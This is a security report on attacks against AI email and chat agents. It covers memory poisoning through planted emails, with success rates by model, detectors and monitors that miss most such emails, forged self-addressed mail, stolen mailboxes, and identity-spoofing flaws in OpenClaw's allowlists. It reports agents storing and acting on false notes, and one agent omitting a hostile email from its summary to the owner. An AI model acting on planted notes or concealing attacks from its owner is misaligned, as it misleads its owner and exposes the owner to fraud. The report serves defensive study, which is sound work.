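The checklist probably did best against identity attacks because its first question is whether the action came from a clear instruction by the owner. Stored notes alone don't count and need confirmation, so a planted note loses most of its authority. The checklist worked only when the researchers loaded it at the start of each session, because the agent didn't open it unprompted, even before sensitive operations.

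The study counted a pause to ask the owner as a successful defence, but it doesn't report how often the checklist interrupted legitimate work. An agent that asked about every stored destination would be safe but tiresome to use. The checklist also could do little about hidden code, which runs outside the model's reasoning.

### Planting notes by email

Two studies from July 2026 used the route that a stranger actually has.

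In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) sent simulated office assistants false notices about contacts and working procedures, by email or calendar invitation. One notice claimed that a colleague's address had changed. They combined five published memory systems with four models, most of them small, and gave each agent a simulated working week of 32 emails and calendar events before the attack. The agents stored the false notice in about 98% of cases and later acted on it in about 60%.

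The figure is 98% mostly because these systems tend to keep everything that arrives. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran this attack and three others on four memory systems, using web content instead of email, in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*. On average, the false claims made it into memory in 59.4% of cases, and in 47.3% after the attackers tuned the text to be easier to retrieve. Systems that summarise or filter what they store lose some of the false claims along with some of the true ones.

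The rate of later action also varied with how a system presented its notes. Torres and colleagues found the lowest rates, 28% to 63% depending on the model, with ExpeL, which treats memories as examples of past work instead of established facts.

In the other July study, *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the agent had to save information on its own initiative. The researchers put one hostile email among ordinary ones in an inbox, aiming to plant a false fact or preference about a subject such as money, health or computer security. A language model trained on a local imitation of such agents wrote the hostile emails without access to the target. The researchers tested 56 cases on each model. The agent checked the inbox either on its own schedule or when its owner asked for a summary.

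| Model | Stored, on schedule | Acted on later | Stored, owner asked | Acted on later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.4% | 87.5% | 94.6% | 87.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 71.4% | 51.8% | 48.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% | 82.1% | 92.9% | 89.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 94.6% | 82.1% | 98.2% | 85.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 96.4% | 91.1% | 89.3% | 80.4% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 96.4% | 85.7% | 96.4% | 85.7% |

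All percentages are out of the 56 cases. Simple emails that told the agent outright to silently save something never worked on GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6.

The rates at which agents later acted on false notes are probably higher than they would be for false notes in general. Zhang and colleagues started with 200 cases, kept the 108 in which GPT-5.4 behaved as intended when they inserted the false note directly, and drew the 56 test cases from those. Their measure of "acted on" is also looser than the one Wang and colleagues used, because it includes answers that only treated the false note as fact. The evidence shows that false notes can last from one session to another, but not how many would survive months of revision, because neither July study followed an agent through weeks of real use.

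In one run, the hostile email was disguised as a note from the owner to himself. The agent, running GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw, saved the email's content to the owner's profile and then left the email out of its inbox summary. Zhang and colleagues didn't model SPF, DKIM or DMARC. If the forged note used the owner's real address, software that checked the authentication results could have rejected it. If it used only his name, comparing the sender's address with his would have been enough to detect the forgery.

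### What filters caught

Filters built to detect injected instructions mostly missed these emails, for the same reason they would miss the false bank-details message. Torres and colleagues tried two filters. One caught none of the false notices. The other, which used a GPT model to look for injected instructions, caught 85% of the notices written as orders and 6% of those written as polite information. Zhang and colleagues found that a detector for incoming email missed about 92% of their attack emails. A monitor that reviewed the agent's full record of actions missed 93% with OpenClaw and 40% with the agent they built using Anthropic's Claude Code toolkit.

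Torres and colleagues therefore designed a defence specifically for memory. A language model scores each candidate note, and fixed rules decide whether to keep it. The middle of their three policies shows how such a design can overlook contacts. It calculates a risk score

$$V = t\,(1 - o)$$

where $t$ is the risk assigned to the type of note and $o$ is how identifiable its origin is. The guidance sets $t$ at 1.0 for an instruction, 0.7 for a workflow, 0.5 for a preference and 0.1 for contact information. An untrusted email gets an $o$ of 0.2 and an unknown source gets 0. The policy rejects a note when $V$ reaches 0.6, so under this guidance it can never reject a preference or a contact detail as too risky, whoever sent it.

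The policy's second test, for usefulness, adds 0.6 times future usefulness to 0.4 times reliability and requires a total above 0.4. A stranger's claim that Marta has a new address could score 0.08 for risk and, if the model rated it essential but completely unreliable, 0.6 for usefulness, so the agent would store it. With GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, this policy still let through at least 70% of the false notices.

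The strictest policy rejects any note judged capable of harm, for example by redirecting messages. It cut storage to an average of 15% on three of the models, but the small Llama 3.1 8B still stored 77%. Adding a second screen when the agent retrieves notes reduced the attack success rate to below 12% on those three models and to 20% on Llama.

With one of the memory systems, the defence lowered the match between the agent's answers and reference answers only slightly, by at most about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. That average could hide a problem with contacts, since the study doesn't report separately how many genuine changes of address the strict policy kept. The attackers also didn't know about the defence, and Torres and colleagues expect that an attacker who did might get around it. The defence still relies on a model to score the source, and the study describes no check of email authentication,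 so a sender who passes for a colleague could get the same score as a real colleague.

### Why these notes are hard to audit

An owner who suspects that a fact is false can often check it. For example, Stripe's records would show that nobody ever issued refunds in batches. Wang and colleagues argue that trust preferences are harder to check because they are subjective and there is no outside record to compare them with. No log could rule out that the owner uses a particular backup location or wants a certain person copied on proposals, because he might have mentioned either preference in passing.

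Contacts fall between these cases. The firm can compare a new address for Marta with its supplier file or phone Norvale. It has no such file for a new "colleague" whom the agent is supposed to include in client emails, although a staff directory would help.

Searching for strange-looking notes doesn't solve the problem either. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) observes that an attacker can make a forged entry look ordinary, or plant so many similar ones that they become the norm. The owner also has to think to look. OpenClaw keeps its notes in readable files, but they are on the machine that runs the agent and don't appear in the chat. Other systems keep theirs in databases that people can't easily read. Only the owner knows whether a preference is really his, so a useful audit would need to show him each new one.

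### Source labels on every note

The most common proposal is to record where each note came from. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) recommends recording this when the note is written, so that the software can later demote or quarantine notes from untrusted sources.

For an email agent, the label on a stored note has to include the sender's full address and the authentication result. *SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a memory system for several cooperating agents, instead records which agent wrote each note, how that agent connected, its trust score at the time and all later changes. In synthetic tests, malicious agents ended with a trust score of about 0.05 and honest ones with about 0.95. This would not help the firm, because its honest email agent would write the false note itself and the label would show a trusted author. A cryptographic signature on the note has the same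 limit, because it proves only that an authorised component wrote the entry.

If the agent summarises a week of email into one paragraph, a stranger's claim may end up labelled as the agent's own work. *Ground Truth First* (2026) reports that Louck (2026) found this weakness in defences that rely on a note's content or history. An attacker could also exploit a trusted tool that repeats the claim, or arrange false corroboration. Louck's remedy, which ties a note's authority permanently to its origin, reduced attack success to 0%.

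*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) proposes a simple rule in the same spirit:

$$\text{trust in a note} = \min(\text{trust in its source},\ \text{trust in its content})$$

A convincing note from a stranger might score 0.9 for content and 0.2 for source (invented figures), and its trust level is the lower of the two, 0.2. Under a rule based on content alone, a confident tone would earn high trust. The software also has to carry the source's score into anything derived from the note, so that a summary isn't trusted more than the note itself.

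How the agent uses the label matters at least as much. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) tested a memory system that ranked notes by source label and found that its default weighting worked no better than no defence. A stronger weighting seemed to work when the untrusted notes contained nothing useful, but with a slightly more realistic mixture, it let attackers deny the agent information it needed. An email agent would face this problem constantly, since most of what it needs to know about suppliers comes from the suppliers themselves.

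Labels may work better if they limit what a note can authorise. The agent could repeat an outsider's news that a delivery will be late, with the source attached, but never send files or money to a destination taken from such a note. None of these studies tested this approach on an email agent. Zhang and colleagues also recommend source labels, and their conclusion lists content tagging among the defences that reduce the attack, but their experiments did not test it.

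### Asking the owner first

Wang and colleagues also told the agent to show the owner any new preference, contact or procedure and wait for approval before saving it. Storage of planted text dropped from an average of 87% to 5%. Storage of legitimate updates, such as someone's contact details, also dropped, from 100% to between 0.5% and 13.2%, depending on the model. The researchers conclude that models can't tell malicious changes from legitimate ones, and that protecting the files nearly stops the agent from learning.

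That reading seems too pessimistic. The rule told the agent to hold back new contacts, so an agent that held back a genuine one was following the rule. The study reports no owner's answer to any of these requests, but if the owner had approved the genuine ones, the rule might have added one question for each change. However, an owner who sees twenty such questions a day will start approving them without reading, which is a reason to ask only about contacts, payment details and standing instructions to copy or forward mail.

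The question also has to include information the owner can use to judge the change, because "Save Marta's new address?" invites a yes. Showing the old and new addresses, the email that proposed the change and that email's authentication result would give the owner a chance of spotting the fraud, and a call to Norvale would confirm whether the change is real. Software should also hold the change until the owner answers, since Sonnet 4.5 still saved 16.8% of the planted text despite the rule.

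Telling the owner about a change afterwards is a weaker defense. Zhang and colleagues had the owner ask the agent to report what it had checked and done. GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw then left the attack unreported in only 7.1% of cases, down from 82.1%. It still stored the false note in 67.9% of cases and, because nobody in the test deleted it, acted on it later in 48.2%. Sonnet 4.5 did not report the attack in a quarter of cases, even when asked. When an agent checks mail on a schedule, no owner is present to ask for a report.

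### A contact list outside the model's reach

The remaining option is to stop keeping contacts in free-text notes. The closest published design, in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), separates untrusted candidate notes from trusted entries, which have a fixed format. The model can propose an entry, but only the surrounding software can mark it as trusted. These structured entries can express less than free-form notes.

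At the firm, the agent would ask to send a document to "Marta Lind", and software would take her address from a list that the model can read but not change. A false address in the notes would have no effect, however convincing it looked or however many summaries it had passed through. The planted backup location would also have failed, provided the list covered upload destinations. No study here tested such a list against planted contacts, so its advantage is inferred from how the attacks work. Using a list also moves the risk to whoever may edit it.

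The software has to enforce the list where data leaves, for example in the outgoing mail server. If it only checks the model's requests, hidden code in a skill can bypass the check and send the files. The list also restricts only where data can go. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a false note that the owner's daily limit for bank transfers has gone up. An agent that believes this will give bad advice without contacting anyone new.

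## Lookalike domains and stolen mailboxes

Once the firm keeps its contacts in a list the model can't edit, software has a reliable copy of Marta Lind's address to compare with incoming mail. Three cases reported by IRONSCALES and Barracuda show how much that comparison can stop. In one, the sender used a domain resembling a known contact's. In another, the message seemed to come from the recipient's own mailbox. In the third, testers wrote from a genuine mailbox they had taken over. Both companies sell email protection and chose their own examples, so the cases don't show how common such frauds are. None of the reports documents an email agent obeying the false sender.

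### A pass for the wrong domain

IRONSCALES's *Lookalike Domain With Full Authentication Sends a Zero-Payload Trust-Building Email* describes an email sent under the name of a business contact the recipient's organisation already knew. The contact's company used a domain made up of its name and "-leadgen", but the email came from a separately registered domain made up of the same name and "-sales". It mentioned a recent phone call and offered to discuss business services, with no link, attachment or request for money.

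The title's claim of full authentication is nearly right. DKIM and DMARC passed, but SPF passed at some points on the message's route and failed at others because the message went through a service that adds signatures to company email. DMARC needs only one aligned result, so the DKIM signature was enough.

The message passed because the sender owned the domain and had published its records himself, including the key that verified his signature. The procedure never directs the receiving server to the real company's records. Herr and Levine write that a pass shows only that the domain's owner authorised its use, and implies no judgement about the message or the owner. They also explain that DMARC avoids advance agreements between senders and receivers so that it can work across the whole internet. As a result, the server has no information about whom the recipient expects to hear from. Only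 the recipient's own records contain that information.

Only Norvale can create an "accounts" subdomain, with a dot between "accounts" and its own domain name, but anyone can register a new domain that joins "norvale" and "accounts" with a hyphen. A model may treat the two names as equally trustworthy, but software that compares the whole address with the one on file will reject the hyphenated one.

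IRONSCALES's product caught the message with a comparison of this kind. The contact had always written from the other domain, and the organisation had never received email from the new one. The software quarantined the message before anyone replied.

IRONSCALES doesn't report asking the real contact about the message, and it acknowledges that companies often keep separate domains for sales, support and billing. Its evidence of fraud is that the new domain had no website or other public presence, and that the text looked machine-generated, with a misspelling and a leftover tracking code. A clumsy sales campaign by the real company might have left similar traces. Either way, the software can safely hold the message while someone writes to the contact at the old address, which a person who only registered a similar domain can't read.

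### Mail that seems to come from the owner

On 7 October 2026, Barracuda published research on a campaign whose emails targeted both a person and their AI assistant. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the sample email had the same mailbox as its From and To addresses. It also had a trusted spam confidence score and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that rely on reputation. It contained a password-protected attachment for the person, with the password in the message, and hidden instructions that could lead the assistant to describe the email as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was.

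An email with the same sender and recipient address looks like a note to oneself. An agent that recognises its owner by address could therefore conclude that its owner wrote the email and treat the contents as instructions instead of outside material. This may be the most damaging form of trust expansion, because an agent usually lets its owner do far more than a colleague or supplier. An agent in the tests by Zhang and colleagues made this mistake with a hostile email disguised as its owner's note to himself.

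A trusted spam score rates how likely a message is to be junk and doesn't identify the sender. A public-sector domain's good reputation is relevant only if that domain really sent the message.

The attacker may have made the addresses match by forging the recipient's own address in the From line. Or he may have controlled a genuine public-sector mailbox, sent the email from it to itself, and put his targets in blind copy. That email would pass authentication, but comparing its addresses with the target's own would expose it, because neither would match. Infosecurity Magazine's account doesn't include authentication results, which might have shown which method he used.

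#### How forged internal mail gets delivered

Microsoft's *Phishing actors exploit complex routing and misconfigurations to spoof domains* (2026) explains how the forged version can reach an inbox. Some organisations route incoming mail through another service, such as a spam filter or an archive, before it reaches Microsoft 365. If they have not set up that connection properly, Microsoft's servers can't reliably tell whether a sender is forging an address, and a message that appears to come from inside the organisation may arrive even though it failed its checks. Microsoft says organisations whose mail goes straight to Microsoft 365 don't have this weakness. It has seen more of these attacks since May 2025.

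One such scam targeted an accounting department. The From and To fields both held the department's own address, with the chief executive's name as the display name. The message looked like part of an existing thread in which the chief executive had discussed an invoice, and it offered a discount for prompt payment. The attachments were an invoice for $9,860, a tax form in the name of a real person whose identity the fraudsters had probably stolen, and a fake bank letter.

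The address in the From line was exactly right, so comparing addresses would not have exposed the forgery. The evidence was in the authentication results. SPF had failed, the message had no DKIM signature, and the DMARC result was "none".

Under the current standard, a DMARC check can end in a pass, a fail, "none" (the domain publishes no DMARC record) or one of two kinds of error. Software that blocks only messages marked "fail" would have accepted the accounting scam, so an agent should require a pass before it treats an address as genuine.

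An organisation can be stricter about its own domain than about others because it knows how its own mail travels. Microsoft's mail headers show whether a message claims an internal sender and whether it came from outside. If both are true, the agent's software can treat the message like one from a stranger. Microsoft cautions that such messages aren't always malicious, and an outside payroll service that writes in the firm's name might send them. An owner can also avoid the problem by instructing the agent only through an application that requires a login, so that no email counts as the owner's instruction.

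### How many domains enforce DMARC

A domain's owner can use the DMARC record to ask receiving servers to quarantine or reject mail that fails the check, which is called enforcement. Many owners publish a record without requesting either, and many publish no record.

Chenard's *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience* covers most of the 100,000 most popular domains, and Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* covers the top million. EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026) covers 1.8 million domains, and DMARCguard's *State of Email Authentication 2026* (2026) covers about 5.5 million. The whole-number percentages in the table are calculated from these sources' published figures.

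| Count | Domains | Date | Publish a DMARC record | Enforce, of all domains | Enforce, of those with a record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chenard | 99,300 | August 2026 | 58.1% | 37% | 64.0% |
| Berezin | Top million | July 2026 | 46% | 22% | 46.9% |
| EasyDMARC | 1.8 million | Early 2026 | 52.1% | 22.9% | 44% |
| DMARCguard | 5.5 million | February 2026 | 30.4% | 12.8% | 42.0% |

The counts use different lists of domains and slightly different definitions, so small differences between rows mean little. In every count, most domains don't enforce DMARC. Popular sites enforce it more often. In Palisade's *State of DMARC 2026* (2026), 83.4% of the top 1,000 domains with a DMARC record enforce it, compared with 57.4% of those ranked between 90,000 and 100,000.

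Progress toward enforcement looks slow. Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to publish a DMARC record in 2024, and Berezin thinks much of the internet did only that. The share of record-holding domains that enforce fell by 0.44 percentage points in the 30 days before his July count. With the most common record in his data, which 58,064 domains publish in identical form, domain owners ask receivers to do nothing about mail that fails the check.

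Several of these counts come from companies that sell DMARC services and may benefit from bad news. For *From Matrix to Metrics*, a university team, Länge, Ballreich and colleagues (2026), scanned the top 100,000 domains daily from April to December 2025. They counted domains that ask receivers to reject all failing mail, including mail from subdomains, and to report the failures. The share rose from 13.1% to 14.8%, much lower than the 37% Chenard found with a less strict test on about as many domains. The team included subdomains because an attacker can invent one if the owner has protected only the main domain.

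Norvale may be too small to appear on any of these lists, but the share of domains with records also varies by mail service. After adjusting for popularity, Chenard found records at 89.4% of domains that receive mail through Microsoft 365 and 80.6% of those on Google Workspace. He warns that this doesn't show the provider caused the difference.

For an email agent, it matters more whether Norvale publishes a DMARC record than whether it enforces one. Even when the record requests no action, the receiving server can check whether a message passes. Herr and Levine recommend that servers write the result into the header when they deliver a message that failed. The firm's software can then hold a forged Norvale message even though Norvale never asked anyone to block it. If Norvale publishes no record, there is no DMARC verdict, so the software has to check for itself whether the domain that passed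 SPF or DKIM matches the one in the From line, or treat the message as unverified.

### Genuine mail that fails

Requiring a DMARC pass will also hold some legitimate messages. Suppose Marta writes to the finance address of a trade association, which forwards her message to the firm's treasurer. The association's server is not on Norvale's list of approved machines, so SPF fails. If Norvale signs its mail with DKIM, the signature usually survives forwarding and the message still passes DMARC, but if Norvale relies on SPF alone, the message fails. Herr and Levine therefore forbid a domain from relying on SPF alone if it asks receivers to reject mail that fails DMARC.

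Mailing lists cause more trouble because they often change a message, for example by adding a footer, and changing signed content breaks the signature. The mailing list's server isn't on Norvale's list of approved servers either, so neither check passes for Marta's domain. When subscribers' mail servers reject these messages, the list software may treat the subscribers' addresses as no longer working and remove them.

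List software now works around this by rewriting the From line. Some lists substitute their own address, and others embed the author's address in a longer one at the list's domain. The message then passes DMARC for the list's domain. To the firm's agent, it may look just like the webmail impostor's message, because both show Marta's name in front of an address that isn't hers and pass DMARC for someone else's domain.

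A filter that requires an exact address match will hold the rewritten message, as it should. Whoever runs a mailing list controls what appears in the From line, and anyone with a domain can create an address with Marta's embedded in it. If the software converted embedded addresses back to the originals, an impostor could get through the same way. Engineers have spent a decade looking for a method that lets mailing lists leave the From line alone. The best-known attempt, the Authenticated Received Chain, lets each server that handles a message pass on the earlier authentication results. Herr and Levine report that no such method is in wide use.

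If a forwarded notice about a late delivery hasn't passed authentication, the agent can still summarise it and label it as unverified. It shouldn't change a record or send a file because of the notice. If Marta's mail keeps arriving through a mailing list, asking her to write directly is safer than having the agent trust everything from that list.

### A request from the real mailbox

Address checks and authentication both fail when an attacker controls the real account. Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026) describes a controlled simulation that ended with a diverted payment of $247,500. The attacker deceived employees, including a chief executive. Microsoft's Copilot, the AI assistant, helped the attacker but was not itself deceived about a sender's identity.

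The testers began with one employee's account, which they had already taken over. Copilot helped them hide sign-in alerts from the account's owner, identify the company's senior people and write to the chief executive in the employee's style. A link in that email captured the chief executive's logged-in session, which let the testers into the executive's account despite multifactor authentication. They then asked Copilot for recent financial correspondence and found a $247,500 wire transfer awaiting final approval.

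The testers emailed the finance team from the chief executive's mailbox and asked them to change the recipient's bank details. They named the real transaction and matched the chief executive's usual tone, and the email passed every authentication check. The finance team made the change and sent the money to the testers' account.

Barracuda says the method is not fundamentally new and that the assistant made the testers faster but gave them no access they didn't already have. A thief who once had to read through months of email can now get a summary of pending payments in seconds, along with a convincing imitation of the owner's writing. Barracuda doesn't report how many times it ran the simulation or whether the finance staff knew a test was under way, so the simulation isn't evidence of how often real staff would comply.

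A finance agent in the team's position would have had no better evidence. An email that passes authentication and matches the address on file is normally strong evidence of who sent it, because impostors can rarely produce one. But a thief who has broken into the mailbox can produce one as reliably as the owner, so the match no longer helps tell them apart.

Barracuda recommends watching for odd account activity and for new rules that hide or forward mail. These checks help the company whose mailbox the thief has taken. If he has taken Marta's mailbox, the evidence is in Norvale's systems, where the firm and its agent can't see it.

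It is hard to tell how often this happens. Help Net Security's *Barracuda introduces AI-powered email security with automated threat response* (2026) reports Barracuda's figure that criminals use one in seven compromised accounts to launch further attacks. The figure comes from a product announcement that doesn't explain how Barracuda calculated it or how many of the attacks involved payments.

### Checking outside email

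The finance team did reply to the chief executive to confirm the change, but the testers had set the mailbox to send those replies to an address of their own so they could answer any questions. The finance team was checking with whoever controlled the account, as Doug and Mira were when they messaged Andy's Discord account.

The table compares the checks against each kind of false message.

| Message | Whole address must match the one on file | Authentication must pass | Call to a number already on file |
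|---|---|---|---|
| From a lookalike domain | Stops it | Lets it through | Stops it |
| With the recipient's own address forged | Lets it through | Stops it | Stops it |
| From a stolen mailbox | Lets it through | Lets it through | Stops it |

Together, the address match and the authentication result stop lookalike domains and forged messages. Both checks run automatically on every message and take almost no effort. Only the call also stops messages from a stolen mailbox. It takes a person's time, so it makes sense to reserve it for requests that could do serious damage, such as a change to a supplier's bank account, which is rare.

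In its account of the simulation, Business Standard advises readers to call the person on a number they already have, not one given in the email. The check also has to use a channel the stolen login can't open. Company chat may not qualify, because the session that opens a Microsoft 365 mailbox may also open the chat. An incoming call from someone claiming to be Marta doesn't confirm her identity either, because the thief can make that call.

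It also matters whom the firm calls, because a chief executive can approve a payment but is not the best source for the payee's account number. In Barracuda's simulation, a call to the chief executive would have exposed the fraud. A call to the payee would have too, since the payee could have said that its bank details had not changed.

Business Standard also recommends that one person start a large payment and another independently verify the payee's details. This works only if the second person checks a source other than the email, because otherwise both may rely on the same false message. The bank can be one such source. India's central bank has introduced a service that shows customers the name on the receiving account before they send a transfer, which would reveal a thief's account unless its name matched the payee's.

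An agent can prepare the check by holding the change and showing a person the number from the supplier file. If the agent makes the call itself, the owner needs the phone system's log as proof of the call. The number must come from a record that email can't alter. If the agent updated Marta's phone number last month because an email asked it to, the call will reach the thief.

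## Lists of approved senders, and how OpenClaw's failed

An approved-sender list, or allowlist, identifies the counterparties whose requests an agent may act on. Software checks the list before the model reads a message, so the message's wording can't affect the result. The list can hold both the address that software compares with the From line and the phone number for checking Norvale's request.

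A list of approved senders works only if it identifies people by something an impostor can't copy. OpenClaw, the platform behind Pinchy and Ash, kept a list for each chat service it connected to. In June 2026, the security research firm IANS reported that on several of those services, a stranger could gain an approved user's access by taking that user's display name.

### What goes into a list

Each entry needs a value that belongs to one account and that nobody else can take over. Chat services assign every account such a value, but names are easier to type. The table sorts the options on five services. It draws on OpenClaw's *fix(security): make allowFrom id-only by default with dangerous name opt-in*, a February 2026 change to the software and its documentation. The Telegram row comes from OSV's *GHSA-mj5r-hh7j-4gxf* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws.

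| Chat service | Permanent value | Value that can change or pass to someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Discord | Numeric user ID | Name or tag |
| Telegram | Numeric user ID | Username |
| Slack | User ID | Username |
| Google Chat | User ID | Email address |
| Microsoft Teams | Object ID in Microsoft's directory | Display name or sign-in name |

The Google Chat row is the most relevant to email agents because OpenClaw's developers class an email address as changeable. A company can give a former employee's mailbox to a successor, and anyone can register a domain that its owner has let lapse. Email has no more permanent identifier, so an approved-sender list has to use addresses, and the agent's owner has to check from time to time that each one still belongs to the same person.

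The software also has to compare the sender's whole identifier with the list. Matrix is a chat network of independently run servers, and a full Matrix ID includes the server, much as an email address includes its domain. According to OSV's *GHSA-rmxw-jxxx-4cpc* (2026), OpenClaw could discard the server before comparing, so an "alice" on an attacker's server matched an entry meant for "alice" on a trusted one. An email filter would make the same mistake if it compared only the part before the @ sign. On Discord, OpenClaw simplified names before comparing them, so two different names could become identical, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25425* (2026).

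Only the owner should be able to edit the list, but OpenClaw failed to enforce this. GitLab's *Mutating internal /allowlist chat commands missed operator.admin scope enforcement* describes a chat command that, until version 2026.3.24, let a logged-in user without administrator rights add entries. OpenClaw also kept a list of settings that the agent was forbidden to change, but its developers did not always update that list when they added settings. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* explains that a deceived model with access to the settings tool could therefore save unsafe values that survived a restart, including values in the controls on what operators may do. Since version 2026.4.23, the agent can change only settings that the developers have expressly allowed.

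The owner must also decide what happens to messages from everyone else. OpenClaw offers four policies for private messages. It can block unknown senders, ignore all private messages, or admit everyone, which requires the owner to add a wildcard to the list. The fourth policy, pairing, is the default on most chat channels. OpenClaw's *Pairing* explains that an unknown sender receives a short code, and the agent does not process the message until the owner approves, using a command on the machine that runs OpenClaw. Codes expire after an hour. According to OpenClaw's *Access control*, each channel can have at most three pending requests.

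Pairing approves the account that sent the message, so nobody has to look up an identifier, but it doesn't establish whose account it is. The code helps if the real colleague reads it to the owner over the phone. An owner who approves a request because of the name on it makes the same mistake as the agent that believed Dan.

An empty list of approved senders should block everyone. In OpenClaw's optional BlueBubbles plugin, which connects it to Apple's iMessage, an empty list made the restrictions ineffective, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-22170*.

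### The flaws of June 2026

IANS's *OpenClaw Zero-Days Allow Attackers to Hijack Agents Across Messaging Platforms* (2026) reports that Philip Garabandic, a security engineer, discovered five flaws. Vulnerability databases have an entry for each affected channel: OSV's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* (2026) for Slack, OSV's *CVE-2026-53849* (2026) for Discord, GitLab's *CVE-2026-53811* (2026) for Matrix, GitLab's *CVE-2026-53857* (2026) for Zalo, a Vietnamese messaging service, and OSV's *CVE-2026-62224* (2026) for Microsoft Teams. GCVE's *CVE-2026-53811* (2026) and OSV's *GHSA-w7m7-3xcf-mp48* list the fixed versions for Matrix and Zalo.

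| Channel | Who could match someone else's entry | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| Slack | An account able to change its display name | 2026.5.3 |
| Zalo | A friend or contact with a changeable display name | 2026.5.3 |
| Discord | Anyone with a Discord account | 2026.5.7 |
| Matrix | An account able to change its display name | 2026.5.7 |
| Microsoft Teams | A user with less access than the person on the list | 2026.5.12 |

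OpenClaw's maintainers advised Slack users to put permanent user IDs in their lists until they updated. The Slack entry gives 2026.5.3 as the first safe version but also includes 2026.5.3-1 in the affected range, so a later release is safer.

The flaws for Slack, Discord and Zalo scored 8.6 out of 10 for severity and the one for Teams scored 2.3, although all four entries describe the same mistake. The Teams assessors assumed that an attack needs particular conditions and does limited damage. But the damage depends on what the agent can do for the person being impersonated, so no score for the channel can measure it.

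IANS calls the flaws zero-days, meaning that they became known before a fix existed, but OpenClaw's version numbers appear to follow the calendar, which would put the fixes in May. There is no sign that an impostor used the flaws, and GCVE records no known exploitation of the Matrix flaw as of 13 June.

IANS describes the attack as a simple change of display name. VPN Central's *Five OpenClaw Flaws Let Attackers Hijack Trusted AI Agent Access*, which summarises another analysis, gives a more exact account. A channel's software might well compare permanent identifiers when a message arrived, but owners could still list approved senders by name. When OpenClaw started, it looked up each name on the chat service and stored the identifier of the account it found. If an impostor was using the name at that moment, OpenClaw stored the impostor's identifier.

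Every later check would then pass, because the software would be comparing the impostor's identifier with itself. The impostor could presumably change his name back and keep his access, and the real user might lose access. The software made this error before any model was involved, so a more careful model would not have helped. In *Agents of Chaos*, by contrast, the model drew the wrong conclusion when a stranger renamed himself Chris.

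OpenClaw's February documentation supports this account for Slack, stating that the software resolves list entries at startup. VPN Central seems to be wrong about Zalo, though, because it blames changeable group names. Those belong to a separate flaw, described in Vulners' *GHSA-F5MF-3R52-R83W OpenClaw's Zalouser allowlist authorization matched mutable group names by default*, while the entry for the June flaw concerns friends and contacts.

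### Why the mistake kept coming back

OpenClaw had already fixed a version of this error on Telegram in February. A Telegram user can give up a username for somebody else to claim, so an owner who had approved a contact by username could end up approving a stranger. From version 2026.2.14, OpenClaw accepted only numeric IDs on Telegram.

In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) explained in April why a fix on one channel didn't protect the others. They classified 470 security advisories filed between 31 January and 15 April, of which 119 concerned the channels through which messages arrive. They examined 35 channel advisories closely and traced 13 to lists that matched names or other values that users can change. OpenClaw had 15 channel modules, each with its own code for checking the list. The developer of each module had to decide which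 value identified a sender, and many chose the readable one.

On Nextcloud Talk, for instance, the software checked the sender's permanent identifier against the list and, if it found no match, checked the display name. The fix removed the second check. On Telegram, an automated test treated the flaw as intended behavior by checking that the software admitted senders by username, and the test passed. The developers later reversed the test to require that the software block such senders.

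Suwansathit and colleagues recommend one shared function that identifies the sender for every channel, which they argue would have prevented all 13 flaws. The security firm CertiK, in its *OpenClaw Security Report*, counts more than 60 ways to bypass the lists across more than 20 messaging platforms. Its count probably includes more kinds of error than the 13 flaws do.

Separate code for each channel can't be the whole explanation, because the February change made matching by permanent identifier the default on Slack, Discord and Teams, and all three still appeared in the June reports. It changed the comparison that runs when a message arrives but left in place the startup lookup that turned names into identifiers. An earlier Discord fix had even relied on such lookups, making the software prefer the identifier whenever it could find one for a listed name. A shared function for checking messages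 would have had the same gap unless it also controlled how entries were added to the list.

Names also stayed in use because they were convenient. Until the February change, OpenClaw's documentation showed lists containing names such as "alice" and "bob", which the developers then replaced with numbers. Owners who had copied the old examples would have lost access if the software had stopped accepting names, so the developers added a setting, prefixed "dangerously", that turns name matching back on. OpenClaw doesn't accept security reports whose only complaint is that an owner has turned on such a setting.

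Repairing old lists carries the same risk. OpenClaw's repair tool for Telegram looks up each listed username and tries to replace it with a numeric ID. If someone else has taken the username since the owner added it, the tool would presumably store the new holder's ID permanently. An owner should confirm each ID with the person it is supposed to identify. A migration can also spread trust too widely. GitLab's *GHSA-f693-58pc-2gfr* (2026) reports that a Telegram update copied one account's approved senders to all the owner's other accounts.

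Garabandic found the five flaws by searching for repeats of the earlier one. His tool, agentgg, turned past OpenClaw advisories into search patterns. One pattern matched code in all five modules, and the others matched nothing. Maintainers could run the same kind of search after every fix.

### Email lists that trusted the From line

A chat service identifies the account that sent a message, but OpenClaw's list failed because the software checked the sender's name instead. An approved-sender list for email can fail even when the software checks the address, because a sender can forge it.

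ZeptoClaw, another AI assistant, checked only whether the address in the From line was on its list. Vulners' *ZeptoClaw* explains that a forger could use an approved address wherever the mail server in front of the assistant was lax about SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Even an accurate, up-to-date list could therefore admit the forger. CVE Reports' *GHSA-4CM8-XPFV-JV6F* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 8.2.

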